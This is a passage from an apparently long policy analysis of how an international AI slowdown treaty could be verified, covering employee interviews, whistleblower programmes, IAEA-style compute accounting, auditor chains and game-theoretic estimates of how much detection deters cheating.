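The objections about secrecy and refusal still seem to hold. Choussat and Khoja may be right that two willing governments could verify a slowdown with existing tools, but their plan requires far more willingness than one based on devices that reveal less. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) describes evaluators embedded at Anthropic with desks and access badges, but even they are there at the company's invitation and do not work for a rival state. Whole-lab inspection is most plausible after a serious AI disaster, when both governments might want a slowdown immediately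 and could not wait for better equipment.

### Interviews

Inspectors can ask employees about things missing from the logs, such as what a manager told them to leave out. A whistleblower chooses to reveal a violation, while someone in an interview may reveal one by mistake. Suppose inspectors separately ask five engineers which model they trained in March, how long it took and what went wrong. If the training run was invented, all five must have learned the same story and must answer unexpected questions consistently to avoid detection.

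Scher and Thiergart proposed holding interviews in neutral places, with guarantees of the employees' safety. They estimated that interviews and whistleblower programmes could be ready in less than a year.

An interviewer might try to learn trade secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides agree in advance on what interviewers may ask, so that employees can report an interviewer who asks about anything else. They note that reliable lie detectors would make interviews more effective, but they do not recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

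### Why people report wrongdoing

A whistleblower programme gives employees a place to report violations, investigates their reports, and offers them protection or money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 well-known whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 87 percent seemed to have a moral motive. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four received death threats.

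Money seems to have motivated only 27 percent of the whistleblowers, but only four of them used a procedure that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. A $1 billion fine would bring a reward of $100 million to $300 million. A treaty would need another source of money for rewards if the violator was a government that nobody could fine.

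Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in 2024 and paid 47 people. Critics say only 30 to 50 employees sort the tips, which would mean at least 500 tips per employee. At least a third of the people Beri and Baker studied seemed to have a grudge, though such people may still be telling the truth. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm the allegation independently. A challenge inspection would be one way to confirm it, and a quota of inspections that need no stated reason would help conceal that someone had talked.

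The 30 cases can't show how often insiders stay silent, because Beri and Baker included only people who spoke up successfully. The cases also suggest that reports may come slowly, since wrongdoing that was continuous and had a known end date typically lasted about three years. As noted earlier, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach even the highest proposed training limit in a little over nine months. To prevent this, a whistleblower would have to speak up while the state was still building the site or collecting the chips.

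American law currently gives little protection to AI company employees who report risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The paper also notes that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers are not yet illegal. An international agreement with precise limits would partly solve this, because employees could report specific violations.

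*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to California's law on AI whistleblowers reduced the number of people it protects. The narrower law is a poor model for verification, because the person who knows about a secret data centre may be an electrician or a purchasing clerk.

### How many people have to keep the secret

OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. Baker and colleagues note that these lists probably leave out many others who might know of a violation, such as the people who maintain the data centres.

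If each of n insiders has a probability p of reporting a violation within a year, and they decide independently, the formula for sampling records applies here too:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives the result for two invented values of p.

| Insiders | Each has a 1 percent chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 287 | 94 percent | 25 percent |
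| 100 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 30 | 26 percent | 3 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 1 percent |

A project with as many people as worked on GPT-4 would probably not stay secret for a year if each person had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in that time. It probably would stay secret if the chance were 0.1 percent, and nobody knows the real figure for a government project.

The insiders also do not decide independently, because they work for the same managers and fear the same police. Suppose there is an even chance that the government has frightened everyone into silence, and that otherwise each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 287 insiders will report falls from 94 to 50 percent. Adding more insiders would not raise it above 50 percent.

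Many people who contribute to a violation may not know that they are breaking an agreement. Managers could tell an engineer, for example, that a banned training run has approval. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to see the declarations that concern their own work. An engineer who trained a model in March, and then reads in a declaration that the chips used ran only inference that month, can report the discrepancy without knowing anything else about the project.

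### Governments that silence informants

Insiders at AI companies can already get confidential advice. The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* describes Third Opinion, a service that connects them with independent experts through Tor, a network that hides who is communicating. But Baker and colleagues warn that Tor cannot protect someone whose computer is compromised or who is under video surveillance.

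Under one proposal, the verifier would keep a secure building near the company, and the state being checked would regularly send all relevant employees there. Because everyone goes, a visit would not identify a whistleblower, and all visits would last equally long so that nobody stands out. Employees could read declarations on a computer provided by their own side, while representatives of both sides supervise from where they cannot see the screen. This would prevent the employees' government from seeing how the employees react.

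The interviews themselves would take little time. Interviewing 500 employees for half an hour each, twice a year, would take 500 hours, about a third of one interviewer's working year. Interviewing every employee would be harder at a supplier such as TSMC, which has around 100,000.

A state might send impostors to interviews or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the interviewees against publication records and social media, and test whether they have the knowledge their jobs require. Each impostor would also be another person who could reveal the deception.

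Whistleblowers may still need refuge abroad. Baker and colleagues suggest asylum, and Beri and Baker suggest S visas, which the United States gives to foreign informants. Neither would do much for someone with parents at home unless it also covered the family. A suspicious government may also see asylum and large rewards as bribes for its scientists to defect. It might therefore accept the visits more readily if citizens of neutral countries conducted them.

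Baker and colleagues admit that a state might defeat all these measures with a major effort to limit what each worker knows and choose loyal staff. Intelligence agencies could still try to recruit an insider, which doesn't require the other state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors. But a government can't always publish such evidence without exposing its source, so other countries may have to trust its claim without seeing the evidence.

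### Projects that need fewer people

The number of insiders is likely to fall as AI does more of the research. If automation reduced a secret project from 287 people to 10, the chance that someone would report it within a year would fall from 94 to 10 percent, assuming each person has a 1 percent chance of reporting it that year. The remaining 10 people would also be easier to watch and reward.

Baker and colleagues expect companies to keep their leaders, and they think workers may still be needed to build and maintain data centres. But a state could use a data centre it had finished before the agreement, whose builders would have had no violation to report.

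AI systems might also become informants. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring companies to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this training or leave it out, but it would need people to do this, and one of them might report it. AI informants would also need to be reliable, since a false report from a widely used model could trigger many unnecessary inspections.

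An agreement could also deliberately keep people involved in the research. For example, the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would ensure that more people understood the research well enough to recognise a violation.

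## Connecting company audits, national regulators and international inspection

An auditor in San Francisco may be sure that a company has stayed within a limit, but under an international agreement, officials in Beijing need to be sure too. The company has to give its evidence to a national authority, which supervises companies and answers for them to other states. The evidence then has to convince a foreign government that may trust neither the company nor the authority. Nuclear inspectors have worked with this problem for about half a century.

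### How nuclear accounts reach the IAEA

The operator of a nuclear plant measures and records all the material it holds. The national authority collects these accounts and declares them to the IAEA, whose inspectors then take their own measurements. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the basic report, a physical inventory listing, which gives the type, quantity, location and form of all the material at a plant, and any changes since the last report.

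The IAEA uses these lists to check whether the nuclear material at a plant matches its records, and verifiers could do the same with chips. If a count finds a kilogram less than the records show, the inspectors have to decide whether the cause is measurement error or theft. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, either of which is roughly enough for one bomb.

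Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA must check a country's figures by independent measurement. How much it inspects depends partly on how well the national system works and how independent that system is of the plant operators. About once a year the IAEA reaches a conclusion on each country by comparing what the state reports, what inspectors find, and all other information, including news reports and tips from other states, so a false declaration has to agree with all three to go undetected.

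Two regional bodies also carry out inspections. One is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors work for the European Commission. Plant operators in the European Union report directly to the Commission, which passes their accounts to the IAEA. Euratom and the IAEA duplicated much of each other's work until 1992, when they agreed to share equipment and divide tasks, though the IAEA still draws its own conclusions.

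Brazil and Argentina, which both had enrichment programmes that worried their neighbours, founded a joint agency called ABACC in 1991. Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. The IAEA also checks both countries, so other governments do not have to rely on the two vouching for each other. Some disputes about secrecy remained. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and the IAEA eventually settled for a partial view, relying on measurements of the uranium going in and out.

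The IAEA safeguards system has a large gap as a model for AI because it was designed for countries that had given up nuclear weapons. The United States and China are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so the IAEA can inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. Neither has ever accepted full safeguards, and an AI agreement would require the equivalent from both.

### What carries over to AI

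Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses and asked whether each could have a counterpart for AI. The ratings cover how complex a tool would be, whether it needs several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Krawec discussed three tools in detail.

The most feasible option is a database of public information. The IAEA's version collects news, government documents, company announcements and scientific papers twice a day. Software tags each item by country and plant and predicts its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a version for AI without anyone's permission and include patents and chip shipments.

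Krawec gives a middling rating to voluntary reporting. Some states voluntarily tell the IAEA about their exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, and could similarly publish summaries of their computing use. But a company can stop volunteering information whenever disclosure becomes inconvenient.

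The counterpart of the inventory listing would have data centres confidentially report all their chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. It gets a low rating, and Krawec thinks it would require an international body with the power to demand the reports. That seems too pessimistic, because nuclear operators' own governments, rather than the IAEA, require them to provide accounts. The United States or China could likewise require hardware inventories at home now and decide later whom to show them to.

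Chips are easier to count than uranium, because uranium inspectors have to allow for dust left in pipes. But a chip's danger depends on what it computes, whereas highly enriched uranium is dangerous wherever it is. An AI authority therefore needs separate accounts of the chips and of the hours they ran.

### One claim at three levels

A hypothetical country has ten AI companies, each running 100,000 H100s, under a treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The government claims that no run on its declared chips broke the limit in March. March has 744 hours, so the government must account for 744 million chip-hours. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run that reaches the limit uses about 700,000 of them.

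1. Each company divides its record for March into segments and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one top hash is left. It hands this over on 1 April, after which it cannot alter any segment without changing the top hash.
2. An auditor at each company picks segments at random, giving more weight to those with more chip-hours, and repeats them in an isolated cluster. A banned run would be about 0.9 percent of the company's output, so 320 checks have a 95 percent chance of hitting it.
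3. The national authority adds up the ten companies' chips and chip-hours. It declares the totals to the foreign verifier, together with one hash that combines the ten top hashes.
4. The verifier multiplies its own estimate of the country's chips by 744 hours and compares the result with the declared total.
5. The verifier picks its own segments from all ten records. For each one, the company loads the segment into an isolated cluster, along with the few hashes that connect it to the national one. Even with ten million segments per company, fewer than 30 hashes are enough to prove that a segment belongs to the declared record.

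The fourth step catches runs that a company left out of its record. If the declared work adds up to only 730 million chip-hours, the missing 14 million would be enough for 20 banned runs, though they are less than 2 percent of the total. Real chips break down and wait for work, so the authority would need evidence, such as power readings, that chips were idle during the missing hours.

| Link | Who could lie | What would reveal it | What stays behind |
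|---|---|---|---|
| Company to auditor | The company, by omitting a run or recording it as inference | Unexplained chip-hours, or a segment that gives the wrong result | Model weights and training data, which stay in the isolated cluster |
| Auditor to national authority | The auditor, by passing a record it knows to be false | A second auditor, or the foreign verifier's sample | Customers' questions, the company's code |
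| National authority to foreign verifier | The government, by leaving out chips or a whole company | Chip makers' sales records, satellite images, insiders | Which company did which work |
| Verifier to its own government | The verifier, by inventing a violation | The host's own copy of the result | Everything except "match" or "no match" |

People tend to forget the last link. A government looking for an excuse to restart development could instruct its inspectors to find one.

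### Why a foreign state would not trust the auditor

An auditor can be independent of a company without being independent of the government. METR may satisfy OpenAI that Anthropic has paused, because OpenAI can sue and METR gains nothing by lying. Chinese officials, however, would also have to consider that METR is an American organisation, and that the US government might legally order it to keep quiet about a secret project. American officials would have at least as much reason to doubt an auditor in Beijing.

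A foreign verifier that spot-checks auditors to save work needs to keep them from choosing which segments they check. Otherwise, a dishonest auditor could pick 320 segments that show no violation and claim they were chosen at random. To prevent this, the verifier can supply a random number after the companies have submitted their hashes, and let that number determine which segments the auditors check. An auditor would then have to falsify results to hide a violation.

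Even so, the ten auditors' 3,200 checks would include only about three segments from a banned run. A verifier who repeated 100 of those checks would have a 9 percent chance of finding one of the three. Spot checks on auditors can expose a careless one, who makes many mistakes, but probably not one who is covering up a single run. The verifier needs about 3,200 checks of its own to catch a cover-up, because a banned run is only 0.09 percent of the whole country's output.

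The domestic auditors would still be useful because honest mistakes can look like cheating. If companies mislabel one segment in a thousand, the verifier's sample will contain about three such errors every month, and each could cause a diplomatic incident. If the auditors traced the causes and cut the errors tenfold, the sample would contain about one error every three months.

The two governments could also choose the auditors together, somewhat as Brazil and Argentina do. Each team would include people from both countries, who would watch the same checks. The difficult part is deciding who may announce a violation. If a finding needs both sides' signatures, the accused side can block it, but if one signature is enough, either side can make a false accusation. Letting each side publish its own conclusion from a shared set of results would probably be better, because other countries could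 then see where the two sides differ.

A more modest remedy is shared technical standards that would specify how to divide a record into segments, how to count FLOP, and how much a repeated result may differ from the original before it counts as false. Without them, a Chinese verifier could not tell what an American auditor's "pass" meant. Standards cannot stop anyone from lying, but engineers can write them before politicians agree on a limit. Krawec notes that no formal standards for verifying AI development exist yet.

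Direct international inspection removes the need to trust the other side's auditor, but it is the most intrusive remedy, and the verifier still has to trust the inspectorate. The Latin American arrangement suggests that governments can combine remedies, with rivals inspecting each other and an outside agency checking both. For the United States and China, a reasonable version would include common standards, domestic auditors to clean up the records, and a jointly staffed computing cluster where each government can check its own sample.

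### Military projects and companies in several countries

Neither government is likely to let foreigners sample the work of its armed forces. Nuclear safeguards allow for military secrecy by letting a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a military use other than weapons, such as a submarine reactor. The state must tell the IAEA the amount and composition of the material, but the agency does not learn classified details. The Euratom treaty also exempts material that members set aside for defence.

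A similar exemption for military data centres would need a firm limit on chips, which would depend on the treaty's training threshold. At 40 percent of peak speed, about 80 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a treaty with that threshold could hardly exempt any useful military cluster. With a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, it could exempt about 79,000 chips. Governments that insist on large secret clusters may therefore have to accept a high threshold or admit inspectors to some military sites.

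A company with data centres in several countries could exceed the treaty's compute limit undetected even if every national authority reports truthfully. If the company splits a run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP equally among data centres in three countries, each authority sees a legal run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP. To catch this, each run would need an identification number that appears in every declaration, so that someone can add up the parts. The IAEA similarly compares exporters' and importers' reports on shipments of nuclear material.

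The parties would also have to decide which government is responsible for what. The country where the chips are can count them and admit inspectors, but the company's home government may be the only one with power over its managers. It seems sensible to require declarations from both. If an American company rents chips in Malaysia, for example, Malaysia would declare the chip-hours and the United States would declare the run, and the two declarations should match.

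### States outside the agreement

Declarations provide no information about countries that don't make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

They expect that the United States and China together could get nearly all other countries to join. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while holdouts could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme offers a milder incentive by giving countries in good standing access to nuclear technology and training. Krawec suggests that AI may need something similar.

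Participants at a UN summit in Barbados in November proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A country that got its computing from a monitored pool would have less reason to build secret data centers, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit. But the pool's owners would need to guarantee supply, or governments would worry about losing access to the chips in a trade dispute.

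### Models that anyone can download

Openly released models create another gap in verification. The developer can account for the original training run, but once people have copied the weights, no company or authority can say who is running or modifying them. Some of these models already exceed the training compute that a strict treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would stop anyone from training their successors, but thousands of people would still have the existing weights.

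Open release makes it easier for foreign evaluators to check what a model can do. A Chinese evaluator can download an American open model and test it directly, without relying on an auditor or wondering whether the company submitted a weaker version. But the evaluator can do this only after release, when it is too late to act on a bad result by withholding the weights. A national authority would therefore have to test the model before its developer publishes the weights, and foreign governments would also want to see the results before publication.

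### Institutions in the draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives national auditors a much smaller role than nuclear safeguards give national authorities. Its technical body coordinates verification, but the treaty relies mainly on the two powers checking each other independently, because neither would accept another body's assurance on a matter this serious.

In the draft, intelligence agencies and domestic police would search for existing chips. Once the chips were in monitored facilities, inspectors would have continuing physical access to them. The coalition would meanwhile develop tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms, which would let it permit more kinds of work with fewer inspections. Scher and colleagues propose reaching this arrangement in stages.

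The proposed executive council would at first include only the United States and China, so that it could change the rules quickly, and would later admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. It could act faster than the UN. But smaller countries would have to follow rules they had no part in writing, including some that host the data centres and chip factories inspectors need to enter. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would be an especially awkward case because China does not recognise its government.

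Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty, the United States would give up its lead in AI, verification might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say that the political will for the treaty does not exist today.

### Amodei's proposals for a national authority

The United States lacks a strong national regulator to connect company audits to international inspection. Companies are admitting evaluators and have promised to admit auditors under the White House Accord, but no federal body can compel them to do either, and none is required to receive the results. In November, Amodei proposed filling this gap with a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier development in general.

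VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases. Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

Anthropic has begun with a weaker version of its own. According to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Both commitments contain dates, so an embedded evaluator could confirm them fairly easily, but China would still have to trust the evaluator's report.

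David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. That is a fair objection to auditing every model, and a law could address it by exempting small developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

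Others think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that states should remain free to go further but considered Anthropic's own best practices "woefully inadequate". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. An authority would partly answer Karpf's objection if it had its own inspectors, but not if it only read reports from evaluators the companies had chosen.

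A confidential bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in October suggests how the links might work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) states that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the department.

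Under Anthropic's draft bill, the department could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

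Anthropic's earlier framework, from June, had a stronger safeguard. According to The Decoder, it proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not pick the most lenient one. Assignment by the government would reassure competing companies but not China, which might prefer an evaluator that the US government had not picked.

The bill's timetable would also fit poorly with a treaty. The draft treaty allows only 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, so the US government might have to respond to China before the bill's 72 hours were up and its own evaluator had reported. If Congress passes a law of this kind, also requiring companies to hash and keep their computing records would add little burden. Nobody abroad could inspect the records yet, but they would be available, and hard to alter, if the United States later joined an agreement.

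### The Paris Call and the UN

France published the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November. It states that no state, company or international organisation can manage the risks alone (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, Government.nl, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed, promising ways to shut down their systems. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power (*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

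President Emmanuel Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reported that he also argued companies should have to accept the call's principles to gain access to markets. That would give the call some force, since few AI companies could do without the European market. But regulators would still need a way to tell whether companies that accepted the principles were following them.

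On 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. He also wants countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua. Common testing methods would supply some of the standards that a foreign verifier needs. The published outline does not mention counting chips or inspecting data centres. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, before the framework's deadline.

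The UN's advantage is its broad membership. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first dialogue on AI governance, in July, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Their participation is a useful start for an agreement that must eventually cover nearly every country, though most of the evidence that matters today is in just two countries.

### Which links exist

The table shows how far the chain reached in early December 2026.

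| Link | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Company fixes its records | Prototypes, such as Anthropic's signing of its internal traffic | A common format and a duty to hand over hashes |
| Auditor checks the company | METR's team at Anthropic; auditors that other companies have promised | Routine sampling of computing records |
| Auditor reports to a national authority | Proposals in the United States | A federal law, and a body with technical staff |
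| Authority declares totals to other states | A US-China channel for incidents; a promise of shared alerts in the Paris Call | Any declaration of chips or computing |
| Foreign verifier checks for itself | Satellites, trade records, spies | The right to visit a site or sample a record |

The verification chain is most developed within companies and weakest at the international level, where existing arrangements cover warnings about accidents but not records of chips or computing. Krawec recommends an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's Global Partnership on AI. China does not belong to that partnership, so the UN or a joint project between the US and Chinese governments would be better suited to linking the two countries.

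## How much detection is enough to deter cheating

Even if the United States and China built everything still needed to get from company audits to international inspection, they would miss some violations. An agreement can survive this if cheating looks too risky to be worthwhile and the other side usually detects it in time to respond.

### When cheating is a bad bet

Consider a government deciding whether to carry out a secret training run. If its rival doesn't find out in time, the government ends up better off than under the agreement by an amount G. If the rival finds out and responds, the government ends up worse off by an amount L. With a probability p of detection in time, cheating doesn't pay if

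p × L > (1 − p) × G

So p has to exceed G ÷ (G + L). The threshold is 50 percent if the possible gain equals the possible loss, and 90 percent if the gain is nine times the loss.

In Gan's example of a pause, undetected cheating raises a country's payoff from 2.5 to 3.2, and detected cheating lowers it to 1.0. The gain from undetected cheating (G) is 0.7 and the loss from detected cheating (L) is 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the government valued control over AI at 10 instead of 4, the same formulas would put the threshold at 54 percent. A verifier can only guess how much its rival values control, so it should aim well above the calculated figure.

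Deterrence depends on the would-be cheat's own estimate of p, the probability of detection. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the checks, so that both sides can trust them, and keeping others secret, so that a government planning a violation would not know everything it had to evade.

### Combining checks

Several mediocre checks can together detect most violations. Suppose three independent checks detect 50, 60 and 70 percent of violations. All three miss a violation with probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, so together they detect 94 percent.

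The three checks together detect less cheating if one trick can defeat them all. If there is a 20 percent chance that the cheater has such a trick, the combined chance of detection falls to 75 percent. If the two weaker checks catch only violations that the strongest also catches, they add nothing, and the combined chance is 70 percent.

Baker and colleagues argue that states could eventually build six "largely independent" layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, so it has to cover four tasks:

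1. Confirm that the declared work really took place as described.
2. Confirm that the declared work follows the rules.
3. Rule out undeclared work on declared chips.
4. Rule out undeclared clusters of chips.

A cheat needs to get past the checks on only one of these tasks, so it will choose the task with the weakest checks. The table illustrates the effect with invented detection rates for two ways of hiding a training run.

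| Check | Run recorded as inference at a declared site | Run at a hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | 80 percent | 0 |
| Chip accounting | 0 | 30 percent |
| Whistleblowers | 40 percent | 40 percent |
| All three together | 88 percent | 58 percent |

A cheater would choose the hidden site, so the system's real detection rate is 58 percent. Raising the taps' detection rate to 99 percent would not change that, but raising chip accounting's rate from 30 to 60 percent would increase it to 76 percent. The calculation leaves out the extra cost of a hidden site and the possibility that a cheater might split the work between the two routes.

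The assumption that detection layers fail independently is most plausible between technical and human layers. A flaw in a chip's security doesn't make an engineer less likely to report cheating, and intimidating the workforce doesn't change a power reading. Layers within each group are more likely to fail together. Fear of the same police could silence both whistleblowers and interviewees, and the network taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted cluster to analyze their data.

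The layers also overlap most at hidden sites, where verification is already weakest. Chips that block forbidden work could make a hidden cluster useless, but verifiers would first have to find every chip factory, and perhaps the older clusters that lack the feature. Baker and colleagues expect verifiers to do this with satellites and human sources, so the chip layer would partly depend on the others. Six layers might therefore provide six separate assurances about declared data centres but fewer about undeclared ones.

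### False alarms and doubtful findings

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Suppose, again using invented rates, that each of the three checks above has a 5 percent chance each year of raising an alarm about an honest country, and that there is a 5 percent chance that the rival is cheating in a given year. The verifier has to decide how many alarms justify an accusation.

| Alarms needed for an accusation | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of accusing an honest country | Chance that an accusation is correct |
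|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94 percent | 14 percent | 26 percent |
| Two | 65 percent | 0.7 percent | 83 percent |
| Three | 21 percent | 0.01 percent | 99 percent |

If governments restarted development after any single alarm, about three in four restarts would be mistakes, and an honest country would have a 79 percent chance of being falsely accused at least once within ten years. Waiting for all three alarms would avoid nearly all false accusations, but would give only a 21 percent chance of detecting cheating. In Gan's example, deterrence requires a 32 percent chance. Requiring two alarms would give a 65 percent chance, about twice what is needed.

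False alarms also weaken deterrence directly, because a country that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. If an honest country in Gan's example had a 20 percent chance of triggering a restart through a false alarm, the probability of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 32 to 45 percent.

The verifier still shouldn't ignore a single alarm, so an agreement needs a way to investigate before anyone retaliates. Baker and colleagues describe a series of increasingly costly steps:

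1. Ask for an explanation. A standing commission of experts from both sides could handle this, as in some arms control agreements.
2. Investigate the site or people in question more closely, for example by repeating a larger sample of the data centre's work.
3. Use more intrusive methods. A test that normally reports only "pass" or "fail" could release more detail, and inspectors might eventually read the code.
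4. In an extreme case, demand that the suspect clusters shut down during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty. This would discourage a state from carrying out one large violation as a series of doubtful small ones.

An honest prover has a reason to keep good records, because sloppy ones lead to expensive investigations. But a dishonest prover can use an investigation to stall. If a secret project needs eight months to reach its goal, a six-month investigation that begins in the third month will finish too late. Negotiators therefore need to know roughly how long a secret project would take.

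### A leader, a follower and a shrinking window

Gan tries to calculate that time and how it changes during a pause. In the model, one country leads and the other is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up knowledge the leader developed. Diffusion closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month and initially provides 81 percent of the follower's progress.

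If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it approaches, and eventually has to rely on its own slower research. It therefore needs more than six months to catch up. In a simplified version where its own research runs at a constant speed,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

where u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, and ln is the natural logarithm. If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months. The full model, in which research speeds up over time, uses the same 12 months as its starting point.

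The countries then play a game at each review of the agreement:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring.
3. Each country either pauses or secretly advances.
4. If one advances alone, the monitoring may reveal it. The findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month.
5. If a finding arrives in time, the other country can restart.

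If monitoring produces an average of m findings per month, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach the 32 percent chance that deters a breakout, m × w has to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, that means about 0.032 findings per month. At that rate, discovering a breakout would take 31 months on average, but the 32 percent chance of discovery within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating unattractive.

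Monitoring at rate m reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a reduction larger than that, which limits m to 0.056. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks because the pause stops work on stronger models but not the installation of chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so research speed doubles only once a year. A follower that breaks out two years into the pause still has the same gap to close but has far more chips. The table shows how this affects the agreement.

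| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Each country's payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last column falls below 1.0 at 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. A rule that allowed a year to detect cheating would work at the start of this agreement but would be far too slow by its second year.

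At the 32 percent threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring even at the start, and would cost each country more than three times what it gains from cooperating. The most monitoring the two countries would pay for in this example gives a 49 percent chance of detection in the first window, which is enough to make cheating unattractive but not enough to make it likely to fail.

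### What would make the agreement last longer

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8 of Gan's proposed 36-month pause. After that, too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting.

The countries could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that both are doing it. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk assumed in the game raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Breakout becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

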